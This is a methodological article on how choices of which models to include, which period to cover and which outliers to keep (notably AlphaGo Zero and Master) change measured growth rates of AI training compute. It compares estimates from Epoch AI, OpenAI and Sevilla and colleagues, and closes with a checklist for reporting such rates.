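Choosing the top N models mostly avoids the problem of missing small models, because those would not have qualified anyway, but it also changes what the growth rate measures. Suppose a database takes the ten largest of 100 models in year 0, and the number of models grows by 18% a year. By year 10, it takes the ten largest of 523, so the selected share has fallen from 10% to 1.9%. With the same distribution as before, measured growth is about 5.0x instead of 4x. This is a fair description of growth among the largest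 models, but it doesn't apply to the average model.

Sevilla and colleagues warned against fitting trends to models that set a new record for compute, because a few extreme projects can dominate the result. They had only seven such models from 2009 to 2016, too few to estimate the doubling time precisely, and its 95% range ran from 3.1 to 11.9 months.

Changing N can also change the apparent causes of growth while the growth rate stays steady. When Epoch AI divided compute growth into its sources, it found no statistically significant difference between the slopes for the top 5, 10 and 15 models, but the estimated contribution from using more chips was 0.48 for the top 5 and 0.40 for the top 10. Agreement between different values of N is also weak evidence that the record is complete, because a secret model at the very top would be missing from every version.

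### Checking against experiments

Experiments can avoid selection bias in studies of algorithmic progress, which is the improvement in training methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less data or compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines what happens when researchers estimate this progress from existing models. In simplified form,

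loss = B / (q × D)^β × e^(−g × years)

Loss is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and q is the hidden quality of the developer's methods. B is a constant, β measures how much extra data helps, and g measures yearly progress. Researchers use g / β to express that progress as an equivalent increase in data.

If firms with the largest datasets also have the best methods, some of the benefit of the methods will appear in a regression as an effect of the data. The estimate of β will then be too high, and progress will look too slow. Listing every model in a database would not remove this bias, because it comes from which firms use large datasets.

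Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, which rules out this bias. Comparing their value with one estimated from existing models gives some idea of the bias's size. No similar experiment can correct a growth rate for training compute, because that rate describes what companies actually did. Researchers can correct it only by finding the missing models or estimating how many there are.

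## How inclusion choices change measured growth rates

Growth rates calculated from the same database and the same compute figures can differ by more than 40%, depending on which models are included. In its 2024 article on compute growth, for example, Epoch AI applied three selection rules to its data from 2010 to May 2024.

| Models kept | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
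| All notable models with known compute | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| The running top 10 by compute | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |

The top and bottom rows both describe models that were large for their time, but their intervals are far apart. Each interval is narrow enough that a reader who saw only that row would think the growth rate was known quite precisely.

Epoch AI adopted each of the two rules partly because it matched its researchers' intuitive idea of a frontier model, but one rule gives a growth rate of 3.7x and the other gives 5.3x.

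The value of N matters much less, and growth is between 5.15x and 5.44x a year for every N from 5 to 20. Similar results are expected because the lists share many models. For example, every model in the running top 5 is also in the running top 10.

### Why distance from the average flattens the trend

In their study of training costs, Cottier and colleagues compared the running top 10 with three other ways of choosing frontier models. Most gave similar cost growth, but keeping only the 20% of models furthest above the overall compute trend gave slower growth. They attribute this to the rule setting an "artificially flat floor" and leaving out many early models.

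Suppose the average model's log10 compute starts at 18 and rises by 0.6 a year, while that of the leading models starts at 18.5 and rises by 0.72 a year. Suppose also that an analyst keeps only models whose log10 compute is at least 1.0 above the average.

| Year | Floor | Three leading models | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 18.0, 18.5, 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 21.6, 22.1, 22.6 | 22.1, 22.6 |
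| 10 | 25.0 | 25.2, 25.7, 26.2 | All three |

A line fitted to all nine models has a slope of 0.72, or growth of 5.2x a year. A line fitted to the six that pass the floor has a slope of 0.67, or 4.7x a year. The floor removes the two smallest models at the start and none at the end, which raises the start of the line and makes it less steep.

The share of models that pass the inclusion rule also affects the measured growth rate. If log compute follows a normal distribution, about 22% of models in any period are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average, close to the 20% in Cottier and colleagues' version. A rule that keeps the same share of models in every period should give about the same slope as the full list, and the intervals for 3.7x and 4.1x do overlap.

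Growth was 5.3x a year for the leading models and 4.1x for notable models overall, so the leading models' advantage over the average notable model widened by a factor of about 40 over the 14 years of data. Some of that increase reflects larger budgets at the top, and some comes from selecting the top ten from a growing number of models.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, are the best-known outliers in these data. They barely change measured frontier growth over the full period (5.26x a year with them, 5.30x without), but they matter when an analyst asks whether growth has slowed.

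Epoch AI found strong evidence that compute growth slowed around 2018. A trend with a break fitted the top 10 better than a single exponential in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. After the break, compute grew 3.3x a year with the two systems included and 4.2x without them. Over five years, those rates would multiply compute by about 390 and 1,310 respectively.

A single model's effect on a fitted slope depends on its date. If its log10 compute is higher by some amount,

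change in slope = amount × (t − mean t) / sum of (t − mean t)² over all models

Suppose 40 models are spread evenly over six years and their compute grows by 4.2x a year. The sum in the formula is then about 40 × 6² / 12 = 120. The table shows how the measured growth rate changes if the compute recorded for two of the models is 100 times too high.

| Position of the two models | Change in slope | Measured growth |
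|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | −0.10 | 3.3x |
| Middle | 0 | 4.2x |
| End | +0.10 | 5.3x |

This is why the same two systems can make growth before 2018 look faster and growth after it look slower.

The measured growth rate also depends on the shape of the fitted line. Epoch AI's 3.3x and 4.2x both come from a line with a break in 2018, where the slope changes but the two halves must meet. Very large models from 2017 therefore raise the starting point of the second half. Epoch AI also fitted a version in which the level can jump at the break.

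| Line fitted to the top 10 | Growth after the break, with the two systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bend only | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Bend and jump | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Epoch AI compared the shapes using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The line with a jump scored better when the two systems were included, and the simple bend scored slightly better when they were excluded. Using the better-scoring shape in each case gives growth of 4.4x with the systems and 4.2x without them, so most of the AlphaGo effect disappears. The contrast between 3.3x and 4.2x is correct for a line that only bends, but it exaggerates how much the measured growth rate depends on these two systems.

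Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because they are untypical of modern machine learning and used most of their compute to simulate games. Those reasons are fair, but they could also apply to later game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, which stayed in. Choosing exclusions by their effect on the trend also makes it easy to get the expected answer. It is safer to apply one written rule to every model, such as leaving simulation out of all compute figures.

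The question may no longer matter, because Epoch AI has greatly reduced the compute it records for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. In the table behind its chart of compute since 2010, four earlier models used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, and nine used more than AlphaGo Master. Both would still qualify for a running top 10 drawn from that table, with AlphaGo Master in tenth place, but neither would stand out.

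The revision also undermines Alex Lyzhov's 2021 argument, recounted by Sevilla and colleagues, that growth had stalled. Lyzhov's evidence was that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would be growth of about 1.2x a year between the two releases. On the current figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much, or growth of nearly 11x a year.

### Language models and single companies

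Narrowing the list to one kind of model can change the rate more than any of the rules above. The training compute of notable language models grew by 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. Epoch AI started this estimate at the release of the transformer because it had compute figures for only 21 earlier language models.

Language models started that period well behind the largest systems in other fields, and much of their growth was catching up. This is clearest among the ten largest language models at any time. A single straight line fitted to their growth gives a rate of 10x a year. A fit that allows for a bend shows growth slowing in about mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3, to 5.0x a year, which is similar to the rate for the frontier as a whole. Extrapolating 9.5x a year from 2024 would have assumed that language models were still catching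 up.

The 2022 study had already found that growth rates differed between fields in data from 2009 to 2022. Compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems, or 4.0x and 5.7x a year. For games, the estimated doubling time was 4.5 months, but with only 13 systems, the 95% interval for the slope started at zero, so the data are also consistent with no growth.

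The smallest group in Epoch AI's article is the five models in OpenAI's main GPT series, which grew 10.9x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The five are presumably GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since a line fitted to Epoch AI's current figures for those models gives a similar 11.8x. The steps between the numbered generations are very uneven.

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Equivalent yearly growth |
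|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106x | 8 months | over 700x |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163x | 15 months | 53x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 34 months | 4.5x |

A single growth rate does not describe any of these steps. Adding GPT-4.5 lowers the fitted rate from 11.8x to 9.1x if its compute was 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the table behind Epoch AI's chart. The rate falls to 8.0x if its compute was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's article on GPT-5.

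Epoch AI prefers a broader set of models for each company, those that ranked among the company's ten largest at release. By this rule, OpenAI's growth is 5.3x a year, about half the rate for its flagship models. Google DeepMind's is 4.9x and Meta's is 7.1x. These figures also depend on which models are attributed to each company. Epoch AI counted Google Brain's models as Google DeepMind's even before the merger, and it excluded a tiny 2014 model from OpenAI's list because the paper came out before OpenAI had officially started. Including that model would have made OpenAI's growth look faster.

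### When missing values choose the sample

An inclusion rule can also change unintentionally, because a calculation leaves out every model that lacks a required value. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew by 2.4x a year, using 41 models. Google doesn't sell the chips it designs for training, so the costs for models trained on them were based on estimated production costs. Excluding those models left 22 and raised the growth rate to 3.0x a year. That change is larger than any produced by varying N between 5 and 20 in the compute data.

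The same study directly estimated that the purchase price of the training hardware had grown 2.5x a year. Dividing annual cost growth (2.4x) by annual growth in training time (1.2x) suggests a rate of 2.0x. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to each calculation including different models.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it split compute growth at the frontier into three factors. Each year, chip speed grew by 1.41x, the number of chips used by 1.69x, and the length of training runs by 1.53x. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grew by about 3.6x a year, but recorded compute grew by 4.2x. When Epoch AI kept only the models for which it knew all three values, the product of the three grew by 4.3x a year, so most of the gap came from estimating each factor's growth from a different set of models.

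### The 2018 and 2022 studies

OpenAI's 2018 study found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year (which OpenAI rounded to 10x). The 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues found much slower growth, with compute doubling every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, or growing 4.3x a year.

The period covered explains most of the difference between OpenAI's estimate and that of Sevilla and colleagues, although OpenAI used only 15 systems and favoured those with high compute. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own list to the same years, from AlexNet in September 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models. That differed from OpenAI's estimate by only 0.3 months, despite using about twice as many models. Adding the next four years changed the doubling time by two months.

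However, the 95% interval for the 31 models is 2.8 to 6.2 months. This includes 5.7 months, so the check can't show that growth before 2018 was really faster than over the whole decade.

In the results for the later years, compute doubled faster in each part of the decade than over the whole decade, which seems odd at first.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Fitted compute, start to end (FLOP) |
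|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 10^16 to 10^21 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 5 × 10^19 to 10^23 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 |

The last column shows why a line fitted to the whole decade is flatter than the lines for the two periods. The first period's line ends at 10^21 FLOP, but the second's starts at a twentieth of that, and the line for the decade has to fit both groups of models. DeepMind's unusually large Go systems came out near the end of the first period and raised its slope. Ending a study at a famous record therefore risks overstating growth, and the mistake is easy to make because records prompt people to study the trend.

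Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that OpenAI had mixed large-scale and regular-scale models, which followed separate trends. They wrote that either this or the difference in period was enough to account for the gap. Their own figures only partly support that claim. Without the large-scale models, the doubling time for OpenAI's years rises from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes 40% of the gap to 5.7. The 4.5-month estimate also has a wide interval, from 3.2 to 7.8 months.

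Revisions to old compute figures could matter more than either explanation. OpenAI reported a 300,000x increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Over the five years between them, compute would have doubled every 3.3 months, which is close to OpenAI's published rate. Epoch AI's current figures for the two models give an increase of only about 1,400x and a doubling time of 5.8 months. Two points give only a crude estimate, and the new AlphaGo Zero figure may leave out the simulated games. Still, OpenAI's growth rate, the best known in the field, depended heavily on how it counted AlphaGo Zero's compute.

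The 2022 study gives conflicting doubling times for the compute of models that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, the doubling time is one year in the text but 8.5 months in the table. The table's figure is probably right, because it agrees with the start and end values printed beside it. Without the two systems, the table has a doubling time of 7.5 months, but the upper limit of that row's interval, 7.1 months, is below its median of 7.6. Each row covers fewer than ten models, and neither is a good basis for a growth rate.

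The study also gives doubling times of 9.9, 10.3 and 10.7 months for its large-scale models, based on 16, 20 and 19 models respectively. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but a reader who quotes one of these figures should include the number of models. Lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations adds 12 models and lengthens the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

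### The latest rates

As of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's trends page gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, based on the running top 5. This is a doubling every 5.2 months. A separate Epoch AI overview gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. A preview version of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x for the same period, which rounds to 5x.

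The 5x rate matches the 5.0x that Epoch AI found in 2024 for top language models after mid-2020. It is lower than the 5.3x for all frontier models since 2010, but the two rates cover different models and years, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. The 2024 data alone provides better evidence, with frontier growth of 6.9x a year up to June 2020 and a preferred estimate of 4.2x after 2018. The 5.3x figure averages a faster period and a slower one, so it is a poor guide to future growth.

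Lohn also found in 2023 that frontier growth had slowed after about 2017. Lohn used Epoch AI's data but selected models by how close they came to the previous record, a method that is more sensitive to outliers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive to build larger models.

In Epoch AI's comparison, the recent frontier growth rate was fairly similar whether the frontier was defined as the top 5, 10 or 15 models. Starting the measurement in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also gave very similar results.

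The newest growth estimate for all notable models since 2010 is 4.4x a year in the chart's headline, but 4.7x, from 428 models, in the results table on the same page. Both are higher than the 2024 estimate of 4.1x. The new data run to September 2025, but Epoch AI has also added older models and revised some compute figures, so the increase can't be attributed to faster growth alone.

The largest known training runs offer a rough check. In 2024 Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to December 2023 and got 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 4x a year and 8 × 10^25 at 5x. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the compute of the largest known run grew 4.2x a year. Growth of 4.1x a year would have given 4.3 × 10^26, while 5.3x would have given 1.6 × 10^27, about three times the actual figure. This second check depends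 on only two models and on Grok 4 having been the largest run of its time.

### The rates side by side

The table converts doubling times into yearly growth. The sample is the number of models in the fit, where the source gives it.

| Source | Rule | Period | Sample | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known systems with high compute | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 11.5x | None |
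| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 9.5x | 3.8x to 19.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 4.3x | 3.4x to 5.5x |
| Epoch AI | 0.76 standard deviations above average | 2010 to May 2024 | Not given | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Epoch AI | Running top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | Not given | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
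| Epoch AI | Running top N, N from 5 to 20 | 2010 to May 2024 | Not given | 5.15x to 5.44x | 4.8x to 6.0x across all N |
| Epoch AI | Running top 10, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | Not given | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Epoch AI | Running top 10, without them | 2018 to May 2024 | Not given | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | Not given | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
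| Epoch AI | Top 10 language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | Not given | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Epoch AI | Flagship GPT models | Not given | 5 | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | Not given | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Epoch AI | Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | Not given | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Epoch AI | Meta's top models | July 2015 to May 2024 | Not given | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |
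| Epoch AI | Running top 10 | From 2018 | Not given | 4.2x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 428 | 4.7x (headline 4.4x) | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| Epoch AI | Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | Not given | 5x | 4x to 6x |

The intervals from Sevilla and colleagues are 95% intervals. Most of Epoch AI's are 90% intervals, but the one from its study of the causes of growth is an 80% interval. The 2024 article labels the intervals for Meta and for recent language models as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

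In 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as 4x to 5x a year. That range is sensible for the frontier since 2018, but it doesn't fit the top 10 models over the full period, the early years or language models before 2020.

### What the choice changes over five years

Over five years, growth of 4.1x a year multiplies compute by about 1,160, and growth of 5.3x a year multiplies it by about 4,180. The table also shows when the largest training run would pass 10^29 FLOP if compute grew at each rate from Grok 4's level.

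| Growth per year | Increase over five years | Largest run passes 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 690x | July 2029 |
| 4.1x | 1,160x | April 2029 |
| 5.0x | 3,130x | October 2028 |
| 5.3x | 4,180x | September 2028 |
| 9.5x | 77,400x | November 2027 |

Assuming growth of 5.3x per year instead of 4.1x multiplies the compute expected in five years by 3.6, but brings forward the date of reaching a given threshold by only seven months. The choice therefore matters more for planning the chips and electricity for a future training run than for estimating roughly when a run of a certain size will happen. Using the rate for all language models would be a much worse mistake, because it brings the date forward by well over a year compared with the rates between 3.7x and 4.1x.

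Which rate to use depends on the purpose. The rate for all notable models describes the average entry in the database, so applying it to the largest runs assumes that they grow at the same pace. A recent top-N rate is better for forecasting the largest runs.

### What to report with a growth rate

A reader can interpret a growth rate only if its author also gives:

- the selection rule, including the version of any notability tests, and the date of the copy of the database
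- the first and last dates, and the reason for choosing them
- the number of models in the fit, and how many passed the rule but had no compute figure
- the shape of the line, and whether a break fits better
- any models left out by hand, with the rate when they are included
- the interval, its level and the errors it covers
- the rate under at least one other reasonable rule

Training compute for notable models grew by 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), based on a single exponential trend fitted to 333 models. Training compute for the ten largest models at any time grew by 5.3x a year over the same period, but by only about 4.2x a year after 2018 when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded.
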